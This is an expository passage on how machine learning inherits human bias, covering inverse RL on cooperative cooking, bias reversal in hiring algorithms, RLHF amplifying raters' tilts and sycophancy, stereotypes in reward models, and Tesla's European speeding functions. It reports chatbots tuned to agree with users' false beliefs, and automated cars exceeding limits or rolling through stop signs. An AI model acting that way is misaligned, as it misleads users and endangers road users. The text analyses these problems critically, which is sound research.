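Oliveira and colleagues extracted 2,958 recordings of a player picking up an onion and carrying it either to the bridge or to their own pot. Only 476 of these ended at the bridge. For each group, the algorithm adjusted the reward function, a small neural network, until a policy that maximised the reward passed through the same situations about as often as the players had. The network took 18 numbers as input, such as the player's position relative to the stove and whether the other chef had an onion.

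On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, the learned value of an onion in the other chef's hands was 0.27 for Latino players and 0.08 for White players. Latino players shared about 1.7 times as much as White players, but the value inferred from their behaviour was more than three times as high. This is not in itself an error, because reward values need not be proportional to behaviour, but a developer who used the two values to measure how much more one group cared about others would exaggerate the difference.

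The team then applied the learned rewards to six kitchens with different layouts, without further training. In every layout, the reward learned from Latino players was higher for sharing relative to cooking. The test measured rewards along typical paths rather than how many onions the machine shared, so it shows that the learned values keep their order across kitchens, but not that people would behave the same way in them.

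The last test replaced onions with money. At each step, a machine with a regular income and random expenses could keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The machine with the Latino players' reward gave more often. But the researchers had matched "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" by hand, and a machine that receives 0.27 rather than 0.08 whenever the other agent has money will unsurprisingly be more generous. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ in it. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention research in which Maasai men played an economic game differently when researchers described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

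The experiment shows that IRL can recover a difference in behaviour between two groups, but it is less certain that the difference is cultural. Men shared more than women, and the researchers describe this gap as twice the difference between the cultural groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino players and 22% of the White players. A statistical analysis that adjusted for gender still found that Latino players shared more. However, the IRL algorithm did not adjust for gender, so the values of 0.27 and 0.08 partly reflect the proportion of men in each group.

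Generosity also changed quickly. In the second round, participants worked in the less convenient kitchen, and half of them received onions from the other chef. Those who received help shared about twice as many onions in the third round as in the first. By then the difference between Latino and White players was no longer statistically significant. A machine trained on the third round might have learned much more about who had just received a favour than about culture.

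### Cars and pedestrians in four cities

Traffic is a more practical test of whether a machine can learn local norms. *Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* (2024) models encounters between cars and pedestrians in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It treats both as agents with their own rewards and learns those rewards by adversarial IRL, in which one network produces simulated movements and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator's output supplies the reward, so the simulated agents earn more as they become harder to tell from real road users.

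Cars and pedestrians competed most in Las Vegas and least in Singapore, and cars reduced the competition when they yielded. A self-driving car trained only on Las Vegas driving might therefore push ahead in Singapore when local drivers would wait.

The study calls the cars autonomous, but people may have been driving them. It cites nuPlan, a dataset from the same four cities, which *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) describes as 1,500 hours of human driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) gives 1,282 hours. If the model uses these recordings, the differences between cities reflect human drivers' habits, which makes them more relevant to learning from demonstrations.

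They may also reflect road width, speed limits and crowding, whose effects a model fitted separately to each city can wrongly attribute to drivers' preferences. A review of traffic simulation, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), warns that rewards learned by IRL may not transfer to other road layouts or traffic densities. Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025) address the problem more directly by using IRL on real encounters between drivers and pedestrians to study how the importance of each feature depends on the protection the road environment offers.

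### When bias in the data comes out reversed

These algorithms mostly learn from what people did, so they tend to reproduce biases in people's behaviour. Programmers often call this "bias in, bias out". *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that the saying can be wrong when an algorithm predicts the result of a decision instead of the decision itself.

Suppose an employer can accurately judge from an interview each applicant's chance of doing well in a job. In both group A and group B, these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The employer is prejudiced and hires people from A if their chance is above 50%, but people from B only if theirs is above 70%. The company's records contain each applicant's group and résumé, but not the employer's impression from the interview. For simplicity, all the résumés are identical.

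| What the algorithm predicts | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the employer hires an applicant | 50% | 30% | A |
| Whether someone the employer hired does well | 75% | 85% | B |
| Whether any applicant would do well (not in the records) | 50% | 50% | Neither |

An algorithm that predicts the employer's decisions learns that people from B rarely get hired. One that predicts performance learns only from people the employer hired. Because those from B had to meet a higher standard, they do better on average, and the algorithm wrongly predicts that applicants from B are better in general. If the employer became more prejudiced and required applicants from B to have at least an 80% chance of success, the predicted hiring rate for B would fall to 20% and the predicted success rate would rise to 90%.

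The reversal depends on why the employer rejects people from B. Suppose the employer applies the 50% standard to everyone but, in haste, turns away two out of five qualified applicants from B at random. The employer still hires 50% of A and 30% of B, so an algorithm trained on these decisions learns the same bias as before. But people hired from either group do well 75% of the time, so an algorithm trained on performance treats the groups equally. The reversal would also disappear if the résumés contained everything the employer noticed in the interviews, because the algorithm could then compare people with the same chance of success.

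The measure of performance can be biased too. In the original example, 85% of those hired from B do well. If a prejudiced supervisor gives a bad rating to one in five of these successful workers, the recorded success rate falls to 68%, below the 75% for A. The algorithm then ranks A above B again, even though it was not trained on hiring decisions.

Competition will not necessarily push companies towards the less prejudiced algorithm either. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), a theoretical study, compares firms that use an algorithm that reverses bias with firms that use one that passes it on. Firms in environments with little discrimination do better on average with the algorithm that reverses bias, but where discrimination is severe enough, firms do better over time with the one that passes it on.

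### Why inconsistent employers can be better teachers

If employers always reject the same kind of applicant, an algorithm can't learn how well those applicants would have done. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) argues that inconsistent decisions help to solve this problem. A recruiter who usually rejects graduates of little-known colleges may let a few through on a busy afternoon, in effect running a small experiment by accident. If these graduates do well in later interviews, an algorithm trained on the interview results can learn that the recruiter's usual choice was wrong.

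Suppose 1,000 such graduates apply and the recruiter lets 50 through more or less at random. If 30 of them pass the next interview, the algorithm can estimate a pass rate of 60% for the whole group, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A perfectly consistent recruiter would let none through, so the algorithm would have no evidence about the group. In Cowgill's model, algorithms can therefore remove a human bias only if past decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise they preserve the bias or make it worse. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) adds that experts may provide worse training data than less consistent people.

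Cowgill tested the idea by having an algorithm screen résumés for white-collar jobs at a real company. The applicants it selected passed later interviews more often than those selected by human screeners, and the interviewers did not know how each applicant had been selected. The improvement came largely from unconventional candidates, such as people without a referral or a degree from an elite college. Human screeners had judged these candidates inconsistently in the past, a condition the theory depends on.

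Hurried human decisions can therefore have opposite effects on different algorithms. Facebook's News Feed algorithm tries to predict clicks, so it learns any prejudice in a hurried click. In hiring, a hurried recruiter may accept someone they would normally reject, and that person's later performance can correct the algorithm. A car that copies drivers at a crosswalk is like News Feed, because the recordings show whether a driver stopped but include no later result that would show whether the driver should have.

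## How raters' biases enter reward models

The choices used to train chatbots have the same gap as the crosswalk recordings, because they show which of two answers a rater preferred but not whether the rater had a good reason. A prejudice that raters share can pass through the reward model into the chatbot and become stronger in the process.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text, and then usually to imitate examples of good answers. They use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to raters' choices between this base model's answers. They then tune the base model to get high rewards, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

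If the tuning works perfectly, the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to prompt x is proportional to

P_base(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)).

P_base is the base model's probability for that answer and r is the learned reward. The number k is the optimisation pressure, which rises as the developer weakens the penalty. At k = 0, the base model is unchanged.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula to trace a bias from raters to the tuned model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The example below replaces agreement with a social trait to show what the same mathematics would imply for prejudice.

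### From a shared tilt to a reward gap

Suppose a chatbot writes short stories about a doctor. The base model gives the doctor a name common in group A half the time and a name common in group B the other half. Raters compare stories that differ only in the name, and choose the one with the A name 53% of the time.

Only pairs with one name from each group can reveal this tilt. Shapira and colleagues measure it by taking the log-odds of the raters' choice in each such pair and averaging them:

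B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that raters prefer the answer with the trait, in this case an A name. For the doctor stories B is ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. The central theorem covers raters whose choices fit the formula used to train the reward model. With unlimited data, the average reward for answers with the trait is then higher if and only if B is positive. The proof shows that the gap in average reward equals B, so A names earn 0.12 more.

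The share of comparisons that A names win is a less reliable guide. Suppose nine in ten stories with an A name beat their rivals 60% of the time, while the tenth is so clumsy that it wins only 2% of the time. A names win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.02 because a near-certain loss counts heavily in log-odds. Weak optimisation would therefore slightly favour B names.

Real choices rarely fit the formula exactly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap still has the predicted sign if the tilt is large compared with the reward model's error. For a tilt of 0.12, with all preference probabilities between 10% and 90%, the guarantee requires an average error below about 1.1 percentage points on the mixed pairs. A less accurate reward model may well still pick up the tilt, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

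### How optimisation enlarges the gap

The doctor stories show what the tuning formula does to a reward gap of 0.12. The right-hand column gives the results when tuning starts from a base model that rarely uses A names.

| Optimisation pressure k | A names, starting from 50% | A names, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 65% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 77% | 15% |
| 20 | 92% | 37% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 96% |

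At k = 1, a model that starts from an even split reproduces the raters' bias. Each further unit of pressure multiplies the odds of an A name by 1.13, even though the raters' bias stays the same. Tuning can't create a trait that the base model never shows, and a base model that is nearly certain of its answer changes little at moderate pressure. The same figures hold if the stories vary in quality, as long as quality varies in the same way for both groups of names.

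Optimisation makes a trait more common exactly when the average of exp(k·r) is higher for answers with the trait than for answers without it, where r is the reward and k is the strength of optimisation. Under weak optimisation, the trait spreads if answers with it have a higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can determine the result. For example, if every answer with an undesirable trait earns 1, while 99% of the others earn 0 and 1% earn 2, a trait that starts in half of answers rises to 83% at k = 2 but falls to 40% at k = 5, because the rare answers worth 2 then carry more weight. A developer who tested only mild tuning would wrongly expect strong tuning to make the trait more common too.

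Some developers leave the model as it is, generate N answers and keep the one with the highest reward. If the doctor stories are identical apart from the name, even a tiny reward gap means that a story with an A name wins whenever the set includes one, which happens 94% of the time with four drafts. Differences in quality weaken this effect considerably. If they add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the rewards, the highest-scoring of 100 stories has an A name only about 57% of the time.

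### From agreement to social bias

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on questions to which a user had added a mistaken belief or an unjustified challenge. For each question, they generated 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with small, publicly available reward models. The answers that sided with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers produced more agreement as N grew, and on the rest it produced less. The researchers prompted the two sets of answers with different instructions, so some of the gap in reward may reflect tone.

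These experiments are about agreement with the user, so applying the result to social bias is an inference. The mathematics is easy to apply to social bias because it needs only a label for whether an answer has some trait. But the experiments don't show whether real raters share a bias about race or gender, or how large it would be.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, came closer with simulated raters. They ended each answer in a dataset with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then judged the answers. Their bias towards the favoured names averaged about 1.0 in log-odds, enough for them to prefer an answer with a favoured name over an otherwise equal one 73% of the time. The team tuned language models on these judgements by direct preference optimisation, which applies the same formula without training a separate reward model. Models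 that had been equally likely to give either signature before tuning gave the favoured one with probability 0.96 afterwards.

The researchers planted the bias because they knew of no public data that both identified raters and included answers with a marker of race or gender. They found that the same method absorbed a preference for longer answers from real raters. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) found in *From Constitutions to Control* that standard reward models trained on gender-biased preference labels largely replicated the bias.

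Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes can show how raters' biases differ, but not the size of the average bias. If every rater leans towards the favoured names by 1.0, the votes look the same as they would if the raters were unbiased and those names really did improve answers by 1.0. This is a smaller version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and a developer again has to assume something about what raters should value.

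*BA-DPO* proposes a correction that estimates a separate bias term for the names and keeps it out of the tuned model. This removed 81–95% of the shift in the planted test. By default, the tuned model keeps the base model's rate of each kind of name, which helps only if that rate was acceptable. The developer can set an equal rate instead, and Ferrara and colleagues call this choice a normative decision.

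### When raters disagree for reasons the data omit

The raters discussed so far share a bias, but raters may also want different things, for reasons missing from the reward model's input. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from that input, including who the rater is, what instructions the rater followed and any lapse of attention.

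In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is a small nuisance to 80% of raters, with a value of −1, and has a value of 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so its learned reward is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and the tuned chatbot will tend to leave it out.

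A comparison shows which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers correctly by their average value to raters. A reward model could therefore give jokes about group B a positive reward if most raters found them mildly funny and the few raters from B found them degrading.

With more than two answers, the reward model doesn't always follow the majority. The main theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* shows that, with unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to come up, the learned rewards rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. Y gets the highest reward because its average is 72.5% and X's is 55%, even though most raters prefer X.

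| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| X | 55% against Y, 55% against Z | 0.55 |
| Y | 45% against X, 100% against Z | 0.725 |
| Z | 45% against X, 0% against Y | 0.225 |

Y earns the highest reward even though a majority prefers X to either alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as choosing a compromise that no group strongly opposes, and here the compromise favours the minority. X would have won if the developer had left out Z, so the result can depend on which answers the developer includes.

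Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 55% pretended to like Y least, Y's count would fall to 0.45 and X would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such strategic labelling among the failures to expect from RLHF, along with the loss of rare but important preferences.

The Borda result depends on how developers collect the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows the majority if a single rater labels each comparison. Following the majority would change the winner in the table, but it wouldn't help the low-income students, who lose under either rule.

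Hidden context can also be harmless. If it adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average value. Giving more weight to strong preferences would also be risky, since the raters with the strongest feelings may be extremists.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that return a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. They used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when the team combined the two sets of ratings without labelling them. The drop correctly indicated hidden context, in this case which criterion each rater had used. But the method relies on disagreement, so it would miss a prejudice that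 all the raters shared.

### Stereotypes in reward models

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) examined finished reward models rather than raters. They gave each model a short context with two continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it, and recorded which scored higher. For 24 models, they compared the results with performance on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer. Eleven of the 24 were language models tuned by direct preference optimisation, and for these they used the rewards implied by the tuning as scores.

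The table gives the correlation between benchmark score and avoidance of stereotypes, followed by the results for Skywork-8B, one of the leading reward models.

| Stereotypes about | Correlation across 24 models | How often Skywork-8B favoured the continuation against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.56 | 57% |
| Religion | 0.52 | 60% |
| Gender | −0.37 | 36% |

The negative correlation for gender could be due to chance, and it partly reflects the mix of model types. The main finding is that a high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model is free of gender bias. Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse.

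Skywork-8B also favoured stereotypes about occupations, but across all the pairs it chose against the stereotype 49% of the time. A developer who looked only at that overall figure would think the model was neutral. Even two tests of the same bias can give different results. ArmoRM-8B scored male and female pronouns almost equally in sentences about occupations, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes in the continuation test of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely.

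*Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and often gave these texts lower scores. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting the models to take a group's perspective was not enough to fix this.

None of these scores shows that the raters were prejudiced. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's data, the correlations for race and religion disappeared among reward models built on the same family of base models. The choice of base model predicted whether a reward model avoided stereotypes better than its benchmark score did. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't use the reward models to tune any models, so the effect on a finished chatbot is untested.

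### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model by modifying a language model that has already learned from vast amounts of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much the original language model still influences the reward model's scores. They took ten leading reward models and had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while models built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

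The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The difference was largest at the start, narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. It remained with about 77,000 comparisons, and closing it took roughly 100,000 or more. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after about 100,000. The original Llama and Gemma language models showed the same contrast before any rater was involved.

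Christian and colleagues did not test whether prejudice persists in the same way as a preference for freedom over love, which is not an unjust norm. If it does, replacing biased raters would correct only part of the problem. The base model's tendencies would also enter the tuned model twice, through the reward and through P_base in the tuning formula. Those tendencies also come from human behaviour, since people wrote the training text, but a developer who inspects only the raters' choices won't find them.

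### A proposed audit of raters' states

A rater's judgment may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay advice. Most of the evidence for such strain comes from content moderation, and the paper reports no measurements of raters who compare answers.

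If a fraction f of the ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises the probability that they prefer one kind of answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%. This is the same tilt as in the doctor stories, so optimisation would amplify it in the same way.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift and may not make it much easier to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

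The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. Researchers would collect at least five answers to each prompt from every model and measure features such as how early validation appears and how much advice follows. If the hypothesis is right, the pattern should be strong for prompts about distress and weak for neutral ones. But a company could produce the same pattern by making its chatbot warm on purpose, so the audit can't show that strain caused it. To test the cause directly, researchers need companies' records of what individual raters saw and chose over time, or an experiment that varies the raters' conditions.

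Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about emotional style, but the experimental version would also work for studying prejudice. Researchers could randomly assign raters to a hurried or an unhurried condition, as Agan and colleagues did with film choices, and show them pairs of answers that differ only in a name. They could then compare B between the two conditions to see whether haste increases the bias.

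Such an experiment would cover only the comparisons that people make. GPT-4o, another language model, rated many of the answers used to train Tulu 3, the open model family chosen for the audit's pilot study. GPT-4o's biases could enter Tulu 3 in the same way as a human rater's.

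## Automated cars that follow human driving customs

Since April 2026, Tesla owners in the Netherlands have been able to let their cars steer, brake and change lanes while they watch the road. The system, which Tesla renamed in Europe from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving, runs on a neural network trained on human driving. Regulators have spent much of 2026 arguing over whether it may exceed the speed limit, as human drivers very commonly do.

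### What the network learns from

Tesla's *Article 39* dossier, which argues for European approval, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It lists respect for traffic rules among the "natural emergent properties" of this training, along with smooth driving and safe distances. On this account, the network learns most traffic rules from examples.

The choice of demonstrators therefore matters. Trained operators working for Tesla have driven about two million miles by hand around Europe to collect what the company calls Golden Manual data. These drivers should pass on fewer bad habits than ordinary motorists. But a careful driver may still keep up with traffic that is 10 km/h over the limit, and many passengers would call that good driving. The data are also unevenly spread across countries, with about 202,000 miles from Germany and 38,000 from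 Finland.

Rules written for programmed driving systems are hard to apply to learned ones. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain in *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation for the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, that networks which turn sensor data directly into driving commands "sometimes cannot practically be bound by specific limits". Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for such technology if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. Tesla asked for five exemptions, the fifth of which would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to drive at a suitable speed for the surrounding traffic.

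### The study of 708 samples

To support this request, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected moments from its European test drives. In each one, a function had raised the car's maximum speed, the car was exceeding the detected limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. After removing slow traffic, Tesla had 680 samples, and in 98% of them the car drove at or below the median speed of the vehicles around it. It was slightly faster than the median in 12 samples, but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

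A car can pass this test while breaking the law. Suppose five cars drive at 38, 40, 41, 43 and 45 km/h on a street with a limit of 30. A Tesla driving at 40 would be below the median but 10 km/h over the limit. Queueing also partly explains the result, because a car can't go faster than the one in front for long. Since Tesla selected only moments when the car was over the detected limit, the study can't show how often the car exceeds it.

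Tesla concludes that the function corrects for wrongly detected speed limits. That may be true in many of the samples. If the car detects a limit of 30 when the actual limit is 50, traffic moving at 50 is useful evidence of the mistake. But if the car detects a limit of 30 and traffic is moving at 40, that could mean either that the car misread the sign or that everybody is speeding.

Between 35% and 75% of drivers exceed the limit on urban roads, depending on the European country, according to figures from a seminar summary by the Global Road Safety Facility (2023). A car that always matched the median driver would therefore obey the limit in a country where 35% of drivers speed but regularly exceed it in one where 75% do, even with the same software.

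### The Dutch approval and the objections

RDW approved the system for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, including over 1,000 of its own test runs and a check of Tesla's statistics. RDW also requires monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". This is reassuring about common failures, but ordinary drivers would usually cover that distance without a death too.

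Claims Journal (2026) describes two speed functions in the European version. Contextual Max Speed adjusted to the flow of traffic, and Speed Offset let the driver choose a margin of up to 50% above the limit, which would allow 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, set out two reasons for the offset. The car sometimes misses a change in the speed limit and would otherwise drive too slowly, and, according to Tesla, a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers did not. Traficom added that the offset lets drivers speed intentionally. Because speeding is very common in Finland, it expected that drivers might commonly speed with the system too.

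Sweden objected to the offset, and Tesla replied that the human driver is ultimately in control, according to InsideEVs. Estonia approved the system on similar grounds. This argument works better for Speed Offset, which the driver sets, than for Contextual Max Speed, where the software decides how closely to match the speed of traffic.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign organisation, called on EU countries to reject both functions and argued that the offset breaches UN and EU rules (ETSC, 2026). In an earlier letter to ministers, ETSC questioned the claim that the system makes roads safer. It wrote that independent research had found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires.

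Tesla's own figures look much better. Tesla reports that in North America its system had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, depending on the road type, with the smallest difference on local streets. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, congestion or time of day. In Europe, its test cars drove about a million miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. Its trained operators also had no collisions in nearly two million miles of driving by hand, so the European record can't show which is safer.

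### The vote due in December 2026

Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that Tesla agreed to a lower maximum speed offset, which RDW approved on 3 November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* that the offset will return to zero whenever the car starts, and that other speed functions will be off by default. Germany had offered its support in return for the 10% cap and a new name. Finland recognised the Dutch approval in November, according to *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026).

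The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee of member states that decides on EU-wide approval postponed its discussion of the system to 15 December. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described a vote on the 15th as only possible. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the European Commission wanted further safety changes first.

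France, previously one of the main critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Its support matters because approval needs at least 15 of the EU's 27 countries, representing at least 65% of its population, and most of the countries that had already approved the system are small (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). A rejection would cancel the national approvals, including the Dutch one.

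The decision would also affect other carmakers. ETSC points out in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that if the committee authorises the system, the Commission must start adapting the general rules to it. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology. ETSC objects that a committee that meets behind closed doors would in effect set future policy.

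### Three reasons a car might break a rule

Belgium allowed Tesla's supervised self-driving system in the first half of 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) summarises road-test results that a Belgian road-safety group published in September. The car frequently exceeded speed limits, often misread them, and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is prohibited.

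A Tesla may speed because its network learned to do so from human drivers, because Tesla's programmers allowed it, or because the car is using the wrong speed limit. Each cause requires a different fix.

| Cause | What would point to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Copied habit | The car exceeds a limit it has read correctly, with both speed functions off | Better demonstrations or a fixed rule |
| Programmed allowance | The speeding stops when the driver turns the functions off | A different setting |
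| Misread sign | The car displays the wrong limit and keeps to it | Better sign recognition or maps |

The causes can also combine. Traficom notes that a car with a 50% offset continues to adapt its speed to the situation, rather than driving 50% over the limit as it would with cruise control. This suggests that the setting determines how fast the car may go, while the trained network strongly influences how much of that margin the car uses. If so, a learned habit of speeding could stay hidden until somebody raised the offset. Cutting the offset to 10% limits the effect of the habit but doesn't remove it from the network.

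Misread signs probably play some part. On test routes in six European cities, Tesla's safety drivers had to intervene at 68 of 3,539 digital speed signs, or about 2%. In one group of daytime runs, they had to intervene at 33 of 248, or 13%. In some of these cases, the car may have read the sign correctly but failed to act on it.

Overtaking the cyclists is harder to explain by a programmed allowance, because neither speed function concerns overtaking. On Belgium's designated cycle streets, cars may drive but may not overtake cyclists. A network could have learned to pass cyclists on ordinary streets, where it is legal and often sensible, and then done the same on a cycle street. It would then have applied a local norm in the wrong place, which is also a risk for models fitted to traffic in a single city. Or the car may have missed the sign. Belgium is not among the eight European countries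 where Tesla reports the most test and training mileage, so Tesla's network may have been trained on few cycle streets.

A tester could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the same drive with the speed functions off, recording which limit the car displayed, and comparing empty streets with busy ones. If the car still sped on an empty street with those functions off and the correct limit displayed, the learned policy would be the most likely cause.

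### The rolling-stop recall

American drivers often slow down at stop signs without stopping. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because an earlier version of its software did the same. According to Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It did this only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla disabled the function with a software update and said it knew of no crashes caused by it.

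The behaviour was a human custom, but programmers must have written such an exact list of conditions for when it was safe enough to follow. Because those conditions were written into the software, the regulator could easily identify the behaviour and Tesla could easily remove it.

A network trained by imitation could learn to roll through stop signs from its demonstrators without anyone choosing a speed of 5.6 miles per hour, so there would be no single number to change. Tesla's European tests suggest that stop signs remain difficult. Safety drivers intervened in 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, about 7%, compared with 0.3% of crosswalk tests. Tesla classified none of the interventions as safety-critical. That is consistent with cars rolling through when nobody was in danger, but the totals don't show why the drivers intervened, and the cars might instead have stopped in the wrong place.

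These tests are also poorly suited to finding habits that people share. A run failed only if the safety driver thought they had to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. A driver who regards 35 km/h in a 30 km/h zone as normal may not intervene, and Tesla would then record a pass.

### Should a car match the traffic or the law?

The case for matching traffic is strongest when we consider only the cars. A car that keeps to 30 km/h while everyone else does 40 encourages tailgating and risky overtaking. According to UN working group minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission researcher presented evidence that roads with more varied speeds have more crashes.

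It is easy to see how one law-abiding car adds to the variation. If a fraction x of cars drive at 30 km/h and the rest at 40, the variance of their speeds is

100 · x · (1 − x).

The variation in speed is zero when nobody obeys the limit, highest when half do, and zero again when everybody does. So the first cars to obey the limit could make speeds more uneven, even if universal obedience would be best. The Commission's researcher similarly concluded that managing speed works better for all vehicles than for selected ones. This supports limiting everyone's speed, but only weakly supports letting automated cars speed.

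Pedestrians and cyclists gain much less from cars travelling at equal speeds, and they bear much of the risk when all the cars go faster. Suppose a child steps into the road, and the car starts braking one second later and slows by 7 metres per second every second. From 30 km/h, it stops after about 13 metres. From 45 km/h, the speed allowed by the old offset, it is still travelling at about 43 km/h at that point because it has barely begun to brake. Even from 33 km/h, which the 10% offset allows, it reaches the same point at about 18 km/h. An automated system may react faster than this, but that is a poor reason to give up the safety of a lower speed.

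ETSC has estimated that cutting average speeds by just 1 km/h on all EU roads would save around 2,000 lives a year.

The case for keeping pace with traffic is therefore strongest on motorways, which have no pedestrians, and weakest on residential streets. The original European settings did almost the opposite, at least in Finland. Traficom reported that on motorways the car could not exceed 120 km/h, the highest limit in the country, but elsewhere the driver could allow it to exceed the detected limit by up to 50%.

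The rule that automated cars follow will also affect other drivers. On a street with one lane in each direction, a car that keeps to the speed limit slows down everyone behind it. A car that matches the median speed leaves the existing custom in place, and may reinforce it if its journeys later become training data. These effects hardly matter with a few thousand cars, but they could if every manufacturer adopted the same approach.

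### What the driving tests leave out about race

None of this evidence shows whether automated cars yield equally to pedestrians of different races. Speeding endangers anyone in the road, whereas the field experiments on human drivers tested whether drivers treated people in the same situation unequally. A car could obey every speed limit and still have learned to stop less readily for Black pedestrians.

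Tesla's safety drivers intervened in only 161 of 47,474 crosswalk tests, but the published totals are not divided by who was crossing, so they can't show whether the cars treated some pedestrians worse than others. Tesla also seems to have counted every crosswalk on its test route, whether or not a pedestrian was waiting, because on what appears to be a single route, the rainy runs had exactly 75 crosswalk tests for every motorway entry and the daytime runs had almost exactly the same ratio.

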